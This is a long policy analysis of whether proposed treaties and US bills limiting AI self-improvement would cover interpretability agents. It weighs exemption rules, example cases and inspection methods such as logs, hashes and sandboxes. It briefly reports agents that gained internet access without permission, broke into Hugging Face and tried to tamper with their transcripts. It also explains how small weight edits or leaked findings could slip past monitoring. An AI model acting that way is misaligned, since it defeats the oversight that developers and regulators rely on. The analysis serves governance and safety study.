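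Ball and Hackemann also consider two opposing views. One is that alignment research should stop because adults should decide for themselves what to read, and that prompts that get around a model's safeguards protect freedom as VPNs do under internet censorship. The other is that the danger is exaggerated, since governments can already ban models outright and courts in democracies protect free speech. Ball and Hackemann reply that legal protection depends on states being willing and able to enforce it, and that in the United States the First Amendment might even protect companies that manipulate their models' answers.

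Their examples don't include interpretability agents, but the argument also applies to them. If an agent located the features a model uses for a political topic, a censor could use them to suppress that topic, just as someone could use InterpAgent's explosives feature to weaken a safeguard. At present, a censor who controls a chatbot can get much of the same effect more easily with hidden instructions. Weight edits would be more useful to a censor who releases an open model, because people who download the model can discard its instructions but would still have the edited weights.

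## What proposed limits on AI improving AI would cover

Interpretability agents do only a small part of the research that AI systems now do on AI. Several groups want to limit that research by law or treaty. Most of their proposals target self-improvement or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. None of the published provisions mentions interpretability agents, so whether the limits would apply to them would depend on how officials interpret more general wording.

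### Why the proposals are appearing now

AI systems wrote a few per cent of the code Anthropic approved in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026, according to figures collected by Chan and colleagues. Writing code is only part of research. Anthropic estimates that the share of research and development work AI does largely by itself had reached 26% by August. OpenAI and Google report that their staff use AI in almost all technical work.

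In 2023, the best AI systems could complete only research tasks that take an expert a few seconds. Today's best systems can complete some that take hours or days, and if the trend continues, they could handle projects lasting months by mid-2028. But GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can finish.

Chan and colleagues argue that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less. Once AI can match expert researchers using as much computing power as today's models, one company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of researchers, whereas frontier companies now employ thousands. If the returns to research effort stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

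Training time and computing power may well hold it back too. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, however quickly new ideas come. Nobody knows yet whether experiments need proportionally more computing power as frontier models grow, but if they do, the limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an explosion.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tests, each in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Senator Sanders cited the attack when announcing a bill.

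In the July statement, more than 1,300 industry employees also warned that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. According to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and one of Chan's co-authors, the signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

### Five proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, and Representative Ro Khanna plans to ban AI that improves itself. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, wants governments to press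 companies to limit self-improvement. Chan and colleagues would give governments ways to slow automated research without banning it.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who would have to comply | Mention of safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement, November 2025 | Large training runs, and research that advances towards superintelligence | States that join, and everyone in their territory | Possible carve-outs for "safety evaluations" |
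| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Any person or organisation | None in the official summary |
| Human Control Over AI Act, September 2026 | AI that recursively improves itself, or changes its own objectives or controls | Frontier developers and their employees | None reported |
| FLI's statement, September 2026 | Use of recursive self-improvement | Companies, under pressure from governments | Limits last until research has made it safe |
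| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Scale-ups of automated AI research | Mainly companies with the most capable AI researchers | A possible priority for public support |

### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft agreement would begin with the United States and China, and each state that joined would have to enforce it at home. A Coalition Technical Body would update the rules, and either founding country could veto its decisions.

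The main limits apply to training. States would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 required. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no approval. Developers could train existing models further, using up to 10²³ operations.

These limits would hardly affect interpretability agents. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters by gradients or another kind of search or learning. Reading, ablation and steering do not change the parameters. An agent that tries out weight edits and keeps the best one is arguably searching, but it needs little computation. A model with 27 billion parameters, the size of the Qwen model that edited itself, uses about 54 billion operations per token. Writing a thousand test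 answers of 30,000 tokens each would take it about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one six-thousandth of the amount at which monitoring starts.

Limits on training alone would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a run just under the 10²⁴ limit three years from now could achieve what takes 27 times as much computation today. Scher and colleagues therefore added Article VIII, which restricts research.

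Article VIII classifies research by its effect. It covers only work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation needed
- training methods that work outside monitored facilities or evade the limits
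- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the Technical Body would then classify each restricted activity as Controlled or Banned. Researchers could continue Controlled work under monitoring, with their results open to review. Nobody could carry out Banned work, and states would have to stop people from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it.

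Article VIII permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, if it doesn't advance general cognitive ability. Labelling the features of a general-purpose language model isn't such an application, but it doesn't need to be, because the article doesn't cover research that has neither of the two restricted effects.

MAIA's work on image classifiers would almost certainly be unrestricted, as would an agent's description of an attention head in GPT-2. GPT-6 Astra's edit to a very small Qwen model raised the model's maths score sixfold but left it far from superintelligence. The same method could be Controlled or Banned if it produced a similar gain in a frontier model. Anthropic's weak-to-strong researchers would face the most difficulty, because they invent methods for training general-purpose models. Their purpose is safety, but Article VIII applies regardless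 of purpose.

A company can't escape a test based on effects by calling its work safety research. But researchers often don't know an experiment's effect until they have run it. An agent might begin by describing a circuit and discover a way to make training much cheaper. The draft would require each state to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries of this kind.

The notes on Article VIII would extend the ban beyond the article's text to all research that "might" make AI more efficient to train or more capable, including advances in how people run finished models. Almost any accurate explanation of a language model might do that. A laboratory also couldn't count on its agents staying in the same category, because the Technical Body's director could change the boundaries immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both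 the United States and China approved it.

The draft's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" makes a distinction much like the one between describing a model and changing it. It excludes methods that don't alter a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. That exclusion would also cover steering, but not weight editing. Article VIII doesn't use this definition, however, so the exclusion doesn't directly affect which research the article restricts.

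### Checking what AI researchers do

MIRI's plan for detecting forbidden research relies on monitoring the people who could do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to tell apart from restricted research. An interpretability team at a frontier company would be an obvious candidate for an auditor.

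AI agents that do research undermine this plan, because a company can run hundreds of copies of an agent without hiring anyone. Scher and colleagues write that once AI can do much of the work of AI development, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive measures. They designed the agreement to take effect before then. In August 2025, they judged that using existing models wouldn't obviously bring superintelligence much closer.

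Anthropic's estimate of 26% came a year later. It makes a treaty that relies mainly on monitoring training less dependable, though it doesn't show that those models are close to building superintelligence. Interpretability agents are a use of finished models, which the draft covers in the least detail.

Scher and colleagues also doubt that automated alignment research would justify a shorter pause. They concede that the plan might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now, but call it "an irresponsible gamble". They argue that early human-level systems might be unable to solve alignment quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The plan also requires systems that either share human aims or do useful work under control despite having other aims, and Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely.

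This is an argument against depending on AI to solve alignment in time, but it doesn't imply that states should forbid an agent to label neurons while people do the rest of the research. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement says a halt would give the world time for urgently needed research into designing superhuman minds safely, so MIRI wants some safety research to continue.

### Bans proposed in Congress

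A bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. They announced the bill as forthcoming on 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and presented it on 23 September (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it came amid calls from industry and governments for a pause on the most advanced AI. According to Axios, it was unclear how much support the bill would attract.

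*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is close to MIRI's definition. The second is AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second definition is much easier to meet, and it might include models that companies already sell, depending on how a court or the new department interprets "broad range".

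The bill's permanent ban would therefore apply to an interpretability agent only if the model driving it counted as superintelligent, regardless of what the agent did to the network it studied. Nobody could deploy such a model, even to label neurons in GPT-2.

Interpretability could also affect which models the ban covers. The ban includes models that people can "easily" modify to reach human level, and better knowledge of a model's internals makes it easier to modify. Astra's edit to the small Qwen model suggests that such a modification might be slight. An agent's discovery could therefore, in principle, bring a model under the ban even if nobody modifies it.

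The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until the new agency had set rules. The summary doesn't define this term, but it would presumably cover retraining a frontier model and not reading its activations. People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", so laboratories would have good reason to avoid borderline cases.

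Yet the bill might also create work for interpretability agents. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, and someone would first have to find out what in the model produces them. The summary doesn't mention self-improvement or safety research, and it leaves open whether AI could help with this work.

The Human Control Over AI Act, from Khanna, a California Democrat, would ban models that recursively improve themselves (Stan, 2026, *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*). It would also forbid models to change, on their own, their central goals or the controls that contain them and shut them down. Both bans would last until federal safeguards were in place and a new agency had approved the activity. At the end of September, Khanna had given CNBC a summary of the bill and planned to introduce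 it.

Coverage would depend largely on how a law defined "self". Qwen3.5 27B edited its own weights, but no edited version went on to edit itself, so a strict reading of "recursively" would not cover it. GPT-6 Astra repaired other models and did not itself change. MAIA explained networks quite unlike the model that drove it. If the law considered each model separately, it would not clearly cover any of the three.

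But that reading would also miss most of what Chan and colleagues fear. In their account, AI systems improve AI by helping to build their successors, which doesn't require changing their own weights. A law aimed at this process would have to treat a company's successive models as one system. It might then cover a Claude agent that audits a new Claude model, if engineers use the findings to improve the new model and then use the improved model to run the next auditing agent.

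The phrase "on their own" could narrow the ban again. If it applies to self-improvement as well as to changes in objectives and controls, a person's approval of each change might make that change legal. Fan and colleagues already recommend such approval for self-edited models. Whether approval would be a real check depends on how well the person understands each edit and how many edits they must review.

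Khanna's bill would also make it a crime for employees to disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems. This could affect ordinary interpretability research. To test whether a feature causes a model's refusals, a researcher ablates it and checks whether the model stops refusing, which means disabling a safeguard during that run. A sensible law would exclude isolated test copies, but no such exclusion appears in the reported summary.

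The new agency could solve many of these problems by licensing models and approving activities. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report to the agency, and they might want to use auditing agents themselves. Khanna drew on talks with safety organisations including METR, MIRI and Palisade Research, so the agency might well be sympathetic to requests for approval, but nobody could grant them until it existed.

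### Limits until research has made self-improvement safe

On 28 September 2026, heads of state published a joint call for control of frontier AI. Brakel (2026), responding for FLI in *We must pressure AI companies*, welcomed the call but asked for more, including binding oversight and investment in hardware that could help verify a future deal with China. Citing the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, he urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, "until the research to make it safe has been done".

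The wording is looser than either bill's. "Limit" could mean anything from a cap on the number of agents to a near-total ban, and Brakel doesn't define recursive self-improvement. This call alone would probably have little effect on interpretability agents, since it is a request for government pressure and contains no legal test.

It leaves open whether AI would be allowed to do the research that would end the limits. If only people may do it, and Kokotajlo is right about the pace of human research, the limits could last well over a decade. If AI may do it, a company could run thousands of AI systems as researchers and say that all of them were working to make self-improvement safe.

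The kind of research also matters. Auditing agents try to find out what a model does, while Anthropic's automated researchers trained models to behave better, reducing deception and sycophancy. Methods for making self-improvement safe would need to be tested on systems that improve themselves, or on something close to them. A limit that forbade all such tests could block the research meant to allow the limit to be lifted.

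### Pacing automated research

Chan and colleagues include academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, along with employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They don't propose a ban, but they want governments to learn how far companies have automated research and to prepare ways to slow it in advance, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal lawmaking.

Companies would report how much research AI does, how quickly algorithms improve, and how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. They would also report incidents involving AI systems used internally. Independent evaluators might test those systems before a company started using them, or auditors might be based inside the company, as Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors are at American nuclear plants.

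An interpretability agent at a frontier company would presumably count towards the share of research that AI does. This could mislead regulators if they had only a single overall figure. If a company doubled its number of auditing agents and changed nothing else, its reported level of automation would rise, though its models might improve no faster. Separate figures for safety work would help, if companies classified the work honestly.

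If the evidence became alarming, governments could set conditions for further development, such as better monitoring of AI researchers, or cap how far capabilities could rise in a given period. They could also prepare to pause particular research workloads in data centres. A regulator could then stop agents designing a new model and let agents auditing an old one continue, but it would need to see what each was doing and not just how much computing power it used, because both kinds write code and run experiments on neural networks.

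Scher and colleagues distrust automated alignment research as a plan, but Chan and colleagues list alignment and safety among the possible priorities for public support, which could include tax incentives, computing time, prizes or promises to buy the results. They don't assume that this support would solve the problem, and they write that nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to oversee other AI, which fits the mixed record of auditing agents.

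Two further bills in Congress would not limit automated research as such, so interpretability agents could keep working under them. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a response to the July statement, would have NIST, the federal standards agency, track AI self-improvement, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their systems, to report incidents, and to preserve records of those incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu.

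### The case against legal limits

A limit on automated research would delay its benefits as well as its dangers. Chan and colleagues think that faster AI progress could bring new medical treatments years or decades earlier. They also warn that a government could abuse its powers, for example by slowing every company except one it favoured. Scher and colleagues accept further drawbacks in their own, much stricter plan. The United States would give up its lead in AI, inspectors could learn secrets, and an authoritarian government could misuse the systems created to track chips and researchers.

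A limit in one country might also achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They see this as a reason for a treaty, but someone who thinks a treaty is unachievable could see it as a reason not to pause at all.

A more immediate difficulty is that there is no agreed way to evaluate recursive self-improvement, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes in its critique of a proposed federal framework. The framework would leave a government centre to develop a method later with the companies it was measuring. The critique compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies had to report.

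This objection is strongest against Khanna's bill, whose main trigger is recursive self-improvement. It is much weaker against MIRI's limits on training, because inspectors can count operations. But these easily measured limits are poorly suited to automated research, because they would miss an agent that improved a model with a few small edits. Article VIII might catch such an agent, but applying it again depends on a judgement about effects.

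Opponents of limits could conclude that governments should collect evidence first, as the monitoring bill would. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so governments that wait for clear evidence could act too late. Chan and colleagues take a middle position. They want governments to start measuring now and to prepare the means to impose limits. This seems to best fit the present evidence, which shows rapid automation but doesn't settle whether an explosion will follow. However, it requires governments to act quickly once the measurements look bad, and Chan and colleagues leave the exact thresholds for later.

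### The nearest thing to an exemption

None of these texts and summaries contains an explicit exemption for safety research done by AI. The closest provision, in Article IV of MIRI's draft, allows the Technical Body to "authorize specific carveouts for activities such as safety evaluations". It also mentions self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the body's director considers safe.

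The carve-out is optional, and either the United States or China could veto it. Its stated effect is to allow training runs above the 10²⁴ limit or to make approval of smaller ones more likely. An auditing agent wouldn't need this permission just to talk to a finished model, read its activations or steer it, but a team that had to train a very large model as part of a safety test might.

The paragraph does not extend the carve-out to the research restrictions in Article VIII. An agent whose findings would materially advance AI towards superintelligence would still be doing restricted research, even if it produced them during a safety evaluation. It could continue only if officials classified the work as Controlled. Khanna's bill would also leave permission to an agency, so under both proposals a laboratory would need officials to approve an agent whose work fell under the ban.

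## Whether an exemption can rest on the line between describing and acting

An exemption for AI-driven safety research would need a test that officials could apply to a particular experiment. The simplest test would exempt agents that describe a model and still ban those that change one. The main objection is that nobody can separate describing a model from changing it once an agent chooses its own experiments.

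### The argument that autonomy erases the line

The objection has four steps:

1. A causal description of a model requires interventions on it.
2. An agent that can intervene on a model has the means to change it.
3. When an agent works in a loop, no person stands between its findings and its next change.
4. So a law that exempts description also exempts action.

Huang and colleagues and Grant and colleagues found that correlations alone don't show what a model uses, which supports the first step. The second step rests on the arithmetic that turns an ablation into a weight edit. Evidence for the third comes from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), which cites a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, creator of the coding agent Claude Code. At the scale's top level, AI agents start most of the other agents, and people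 intervene only when something looks wrong. Cherny puts Anthropic one level below that and moving up.

The conclusion in the fourth step is not in any of these works. It is an inference from the other three steps, each of which is weaker than it looks.

### Intervening without changing

An ablation does not change a network's stored weights, whereas deleting a gene from a mouse changes the mouse. Some tests do alter weights, such as swapping those of two attention heads, but they do not change the original network if the agent runs them on a frozen copy.

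The agent doesn't have to carry out the intervention itself. It can name a prompt, a component and a replacement value, and a separate program can run the test and return the model's answer.

Some questions can be answered without intervening inside the network. MAIA identified what makes a neuron fire by changing the input images, and on AuditBench the agent often did best with tools that only produced more varied conversation. So the first step holds for claims about what a component does inside a network, but an auditor may only need to know how the whole model behaves.

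The frozen copy is a good reply, but if steering made a frontier model better at research, a company could keep running the steered copy and use its answers without changing the original. A rule built on frozen copies would therefore also need to limit how long they run and what people do with their output.

### What tool permissions can withhold

The second step does not follow, because an agent that can compute an altered run may not be able to keep an altered model. An agent acts only through its tools, and a laboratory can give it functions for reading, ablating and steering but none that save weights or start training.

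*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies list what their AI systems are allowed to do, such as modifying production code or starting training runs, and how much human review each action needs. It warns that such a list may not match practice, because exceptions can be easy to get and approval can be perfunctory. As with MAIA, the limits also have to be built into the software, not just written in the agent's instructions.

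Permissions control files much better than they control information. Llama 3.3 70B, the model behind the main AuditBench targets, takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A direction in its residual stream is a list of 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes, which would fit in the appendix of a report. An engineer could use that direction to edit the model's weights. An output limit just low enough to stop an agent from copying out the model would have to be more than eight million times lower to stop it from copying out the direction.

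Laboratories could release findings only in plain language and hold back the numbers, as Marin-Llobet and Ferrando did with their explosives feature. Other researchers then couldn't check the result.

### Whether a person stands in the loop

The third step is about how a company organises its work, and a law can require the company to organise it differently. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI begins to build itself"), a Chinese commentary, proposes dividing the stages of self-improvement among systems so that no single one can complete the loop, and requiring human approval for every major change. Under such a scheme, an auditing agent would report to people, who would decide whether to retrain the model.

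It is less clear that their decision would be a real check. When Anthropic counts work as led by Claude, a person still supervises it and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Anthropic's definition doesn't require the person to understand the output, and they call approval without comprehension "meaningless". They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who admits to barely looking at raw code any more.

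The problem grows as AI speeds up development. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) estimates that if AI made development 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours on review to keep up. She proposes a hard limit on the speed-up and red lines on how much authority people may hand to AI systems.

The fourth step doesn't follow, because exempting an agent that describes a model doesn't exempt a second agent that edits it. But if one agent describes, another edits, and the person between them approves everything without understanding it, the company effectively has a closed loop. Legislators who wanted to keep the distinction between describing and acting would have to require a break in the loop and make someone responsible for it.

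### Five rules and five cases

Suppose a law bans AI from improving AI, in terms broad enough to catch interpretability agents, and exempts any work that passes one test. The test could depend on:

- the operation: an agent may read activations and choose inputs, but may not alter activations or weights
- persistence: an agent may alter anything during an experiment, but no changed weights may leave it
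- the target: an agent may do anything to a model well below the frontier, and nothing to a frontier model
- the purpose: the developer declares that the work is for safety
- the effect: the work must not make any model more capable

The cases resemble real agents, with some details filled in:

1. A labeller reads activations in a frontier model and names its features.
2. A circuit agent patches activations in a frozen copy of GPT-2 small.
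3. An auditor steers a copy of an unreleased frontier model so that it is less likely to treat its situation as a test. The laboratory then deletes the copy.
4. An agent reads a frontier model's activations and reports that certain training examples are causing a fault. People correct the examples and use them to train the next version.
5. An agent edits the weights of an open model with 27 billion parameters, tests the result, saves the best version and starts again. The declared aim is to make the model more honest.

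Neither MIRI's draft treaty nor the bills in Congress contain these five rules, and no official has applied them. The verdicts are inferences from what each agent does.

| Case | Operation | Persistence | Target | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | Exempt | Exempt | Banned | Exempt | Probably exempt |
| Patching a small model | Banned | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Steering auditor | Banned | Exempt | Banned | Exempt | Probably exempt |
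| Report that leads to new training data | Exempt | Exempt | Banned | Exempt | Unknown until after training |
| Edit-and-retest loop | Banned | Banned | Exempt | Exempt | Unknown until after testing |

The fourth case is hard because nobody in it does anything the law was written to stop. The agent only reads the model, and the people who retrain it aren't AI systems, so a ban on AI improving AI doesn't apply to them. Yet the next model is better because an AI found the fault. The target rule bans the agent's work, but only by banning all work by agents on frontier models. The effect rule addresses the actual concern, but when the agent needs permission, nobody can yet tell whether the rule allows its work.

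The laboratory in the fifth case could satisfy the persistence rule by deleting every edited version and having the agent write down the best edit. No changed weights would leave the experiment, but anyone with the open model could use those notes to rebuild the edited version in minutes. Officials could close this gap by treating complete instructions for an edit as if they were changed weights, but this would also restrict the publication of steering vectors and ablation directions, which researchers now share freely.

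The target rule produces the strangest results. It bans the report that leads people to fix a fault, but exempts the loop that most resembles self-improvement because the model in that loop is small.

### What each rule would cost and let through

The read-only rule would bar agents from running the experiments that show what a model uses, so people would have to do work like the steering in the Claude Opus 4.6 audit by hand. The rule would be easy for officials to understand, but it would still allow improvements that come from reading activations and choosing inputs, such as the better dog classifier that researchers built from MAIA's list of neurons.

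The persistence rule would rule out much less. An agent could ablate, patch, steer and even edit weights, as long as the laboratory discarded the altered copies. The rule would mainly exclude safety tools that are themselves trained models. An agent that trained a natural language autoencoder on a frontier model, for example, would finish with two altered copies of that model. Activation oracles and models like AuditBench's raise the same problem.

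People could still build interpretability tools for agents to use. Legislators could also exempt helper models, but a fine-tuned copy of a frontier model may keep most of the original's abilities, whatever its job. A sparse autoencoder is a safer candidate for an exemption because it can't write or act on its own.

A ban on frontier targets would stop agents from auditing the models that matter most, and it might not stop improvement. The best method that Anthropic's automated researchers found against deception carried over to a larger model. Chan and colleagues, writing about an intelligence explosion, note that small experiments may reveal little about frontier models, but that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. Where such extrapolation works, a company could let its agents improve small models and have people apply the lessons to a large one.

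The purpose rule would block almost no safety work, because every safety team could sign the declaration, but so could everyone else. Even an honest declaration wouldn't fully solve the problem. *ReSI* (2026) describes a system that runs automated experiments to find ways of making a model safer, in what the paper calls a bounded recursive loop. The declared purpose is sincere, but the structure is close to that of AIDE², a system that rewrites an AI research agent and then uses each accepted rewrite as the starting point for the next round. A company could take a loop built for safety and use it to raise a different score.

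*ReSI* describes a loop in which a fixed test checks every update, and the loop can't change that test. The test is a Pareto gate, which normally means that a change must improve one measure without making another worse. The paper's literature review cites surveys that separate this kind of bounded refinement from open-ended self-improvement, in which a system also rewrites the standards by which it judges success. The fixed test is more useful to a regulator than the system's purpose, because an inspector can check an agent's access to its own scoring code much more easily than its owner's intentions.

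The effect rule best matches what people fear, but officials would find it the hardest to apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's own thresholds. One sign of its "Critical" level is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Officials would see this sign only after the acceleration had happened. OpenAI also lists an earlier sign, an AI researcher better than any human, but officials couldn't use it to judge a particular experiment because it describes only the agent.

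A limit on each experiment would not stop small gains from adding up. If the law allowed any change that improved a model by less than 1%, a hundred changes of just under 1% could multiply its performance by about 2.7, assuming they compounded.

Methods for measuring self-improvement are also immature. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the technical literature, found no methods for showing that a training loop's self-improvement stays within a given threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology, which has begun an $875,000 project on the subject, reports that experts haven't agreed which signals should trigger closer monitoring. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom doubted that better definitions would help. That researcher thought red lines become less relevant to the risk of an intelligence explosion as they become more concrete.

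### The leak through written findings

A rule about operations controls what an agent does to a model, but not what people or other AI systems do after reading the agent's report. For example, the explanation of Claude Opus 4.6's stray Russian replies contains no weights or vectors, but an engineer can use it to improve the next model.

In that example, the leak is the purpose of the audit. But a report on why a model gets stuck while reasoning could reach the same engineer in the same way, and fixing that fault would make the model more capable.

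AI companies already treat some written descriptions as valuable to competitors. In November 2026, METR published an assessment that Anthropic had commissioned of how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, supposedly because it might help other companies develop similar techniques. That evidence concerned research methods, but the same reasoning applies to a good enough explanation of how a model works.

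A government could restrict the findings themselves. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricts information about making nuclear weapons from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private laboratory. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

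Such secrecy would prevent interpretability researchers from checking one another's explanations, and a company might not learn that its model shared a dangerous fault with a competitor's. A milder version would send an agent's findings first to auditors, who would pass on the ones needed to fix safety problems. That would slow the spread of findings, but the auditors would have to judge each finding's likely effect, so this version would have the same difficulties as the effect rule.

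Human researchers also publish findings that help people train better models, and nobody proposes to exempt or ban them under a law about AI improving AI. Agents can produce more of these findings. An official who accepted the effect of a team of ten people might reasonably object to that of ten thousand agents, so a cap on the number of agents or on their computing time could limit the effect more than a finer definition of "describe" would.

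### How inspectors could check compliance

Tool logs are the obvious starting point, because they record every request an agent makes. Chan and colleagues observe in their work on measuring automation that such records can make AI research easier to audit than human research. The log has to be on a machine the agent can't alter, because an agent may try to tamper with the log, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face attack. Companies can also test their monitoring by instructing an AI to break the rules and counting how often they catch it.

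An inspector can check whether a model's weights have changed by comparing hashes of the weight file from before and after an experiment. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one weight almost certainly produces a different hash. Matching hashes show that this file is the same, but not whether someone edited a copy and saved it elsewhere, or steered the model while it ran.

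Inspectors could check an agent's log by rerunning some of its entries, much as MIRI's draft treaty would let them rerun a data centre's declared workloads to confirm that the declarations were true. If 1% of the entries were false, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. Inspectors would need to allow for tiny numerical differences between runs. They would also have to account for all the computing time, since rerunning the entries in a log can't reveal an experiment that nobody logged.

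Even complete records of computing time would probably not reveal a small edit. In Llama 3.3 70B, the matrices that write to the residual stream hold about 25 billion weights. An agent could permanently remove a direction from all of them with roughly four operations per weight, or 100 billion in total. That is less than the roughly 140 billion operations the model uses to produce one token.

This weakens another MIRI proposal, that inspectors could require slow cables between chips to prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so slow cables would hinder large-scale training, but they would not hinder a direct edit to the weights.

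Isolation does more to stop an edited model from getting out. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require some automated research to run on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that AI research agents work in strict sandboxes, with no web access and no way to acquire more computing power. Isolation protects the weights, but the laboratory still has to release its report, and information can leak through the findings.

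Inspectors could also work inside the company, as they do at American nuclear plants. Their job would be harder in one respect, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, because they would find no physical trace in a data centre that distinguishes forbidden computations from permitted ones, whereas nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is. They would need access to the software, the logs and the staff.

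Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors choose a piece of research and ask the staff responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as in a thesis defence. If nobody could, work on it would stop, along with any release that depended on it, until someone could explain it. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its permission to release anything.

Their definition of a contribution covers changes to a company's beliefs as well as its products, so a purely descriptive finding would count. But they set the lowest standard for explaining a model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour, because the whole industry understands these poorly. That is fair to the staff, but it means they would have to explain least about what an interpretability agent investigates.

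Licences could combine these measures. The scheme in *当AI开始自己造自己* has five levels. An AI that optimises towards a fixed goal would have to run in isolation and keep logs. One that proposes its own hypotheses would also face resource limits and compulsory outside testing. Interpretability agents would presumably be at this level. AI that does most of the research process would need a special licence and continuous audits. At the top level, the scheme would in principle forbid unsupervised development of fully self-improving AI.

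Of the five rules, the persistence rule benefits most from these checks, because hashes, isolation and reruns all help establish whether changed weights have left the experiment. Logs can support a read-only rule, but neither logs nor hashes can verify a purpose.

### What rules on dual-use biology suggest

Biologists have argued for decades about research that could prevent a disease or create a worse one. In 1975, at the Asilomar conference in California, scientists working on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued its own guidelines soon afterwards, and they still apply to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material.

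These guidelines apply to research that uses a particular technique, much as a read-only rule for interpretability agents would. In August 2026, after almost 50 years, the NIH proposed to replace them. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the new policy would cover all biohazards, whatever technique a researcher used, and remove red tape for low-risk work. A rule about activation patching might need replacing much sooner, because interpretability methods change faster.

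A separate White House policy, released in summer 2026, deals with experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute over the policy, explains that the government will no longer fund seven categories of research. These include work that could help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system, and the recreation of extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus. An independent committee, rather than the funding agency, will review any project that might fall into these categories. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years.

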